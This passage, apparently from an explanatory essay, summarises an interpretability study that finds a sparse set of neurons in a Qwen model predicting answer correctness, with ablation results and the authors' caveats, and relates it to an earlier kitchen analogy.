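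Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for a representation of reward inside language models. They trained a small network to predict, from a model's internal activity before it begins to answer, whether the answer will be correct. Fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough for this prediction. When they switched off the most predictive 1% in a single layer of a Qwen model, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers tested one at a time. Switching off the same number of neurons at random left accuracy at 74.6%. They also tested recall of facts in one of the layers, and switching off the predictive neurons there hardly changed it.

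So the model seems to contain an estimate of its own chances of success, and its reasoning seems to depend on those neurons. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, because the neurons may matter for some other reason, such as having unusually large activity. Even if their interpretation is right, the estimate concerns whether an answer is correct, not what a user wants. In the kitchen example, it would correspond to the assistant's confidence that its soup will pass inspection, not to its estimate of whether the customer wants soup.
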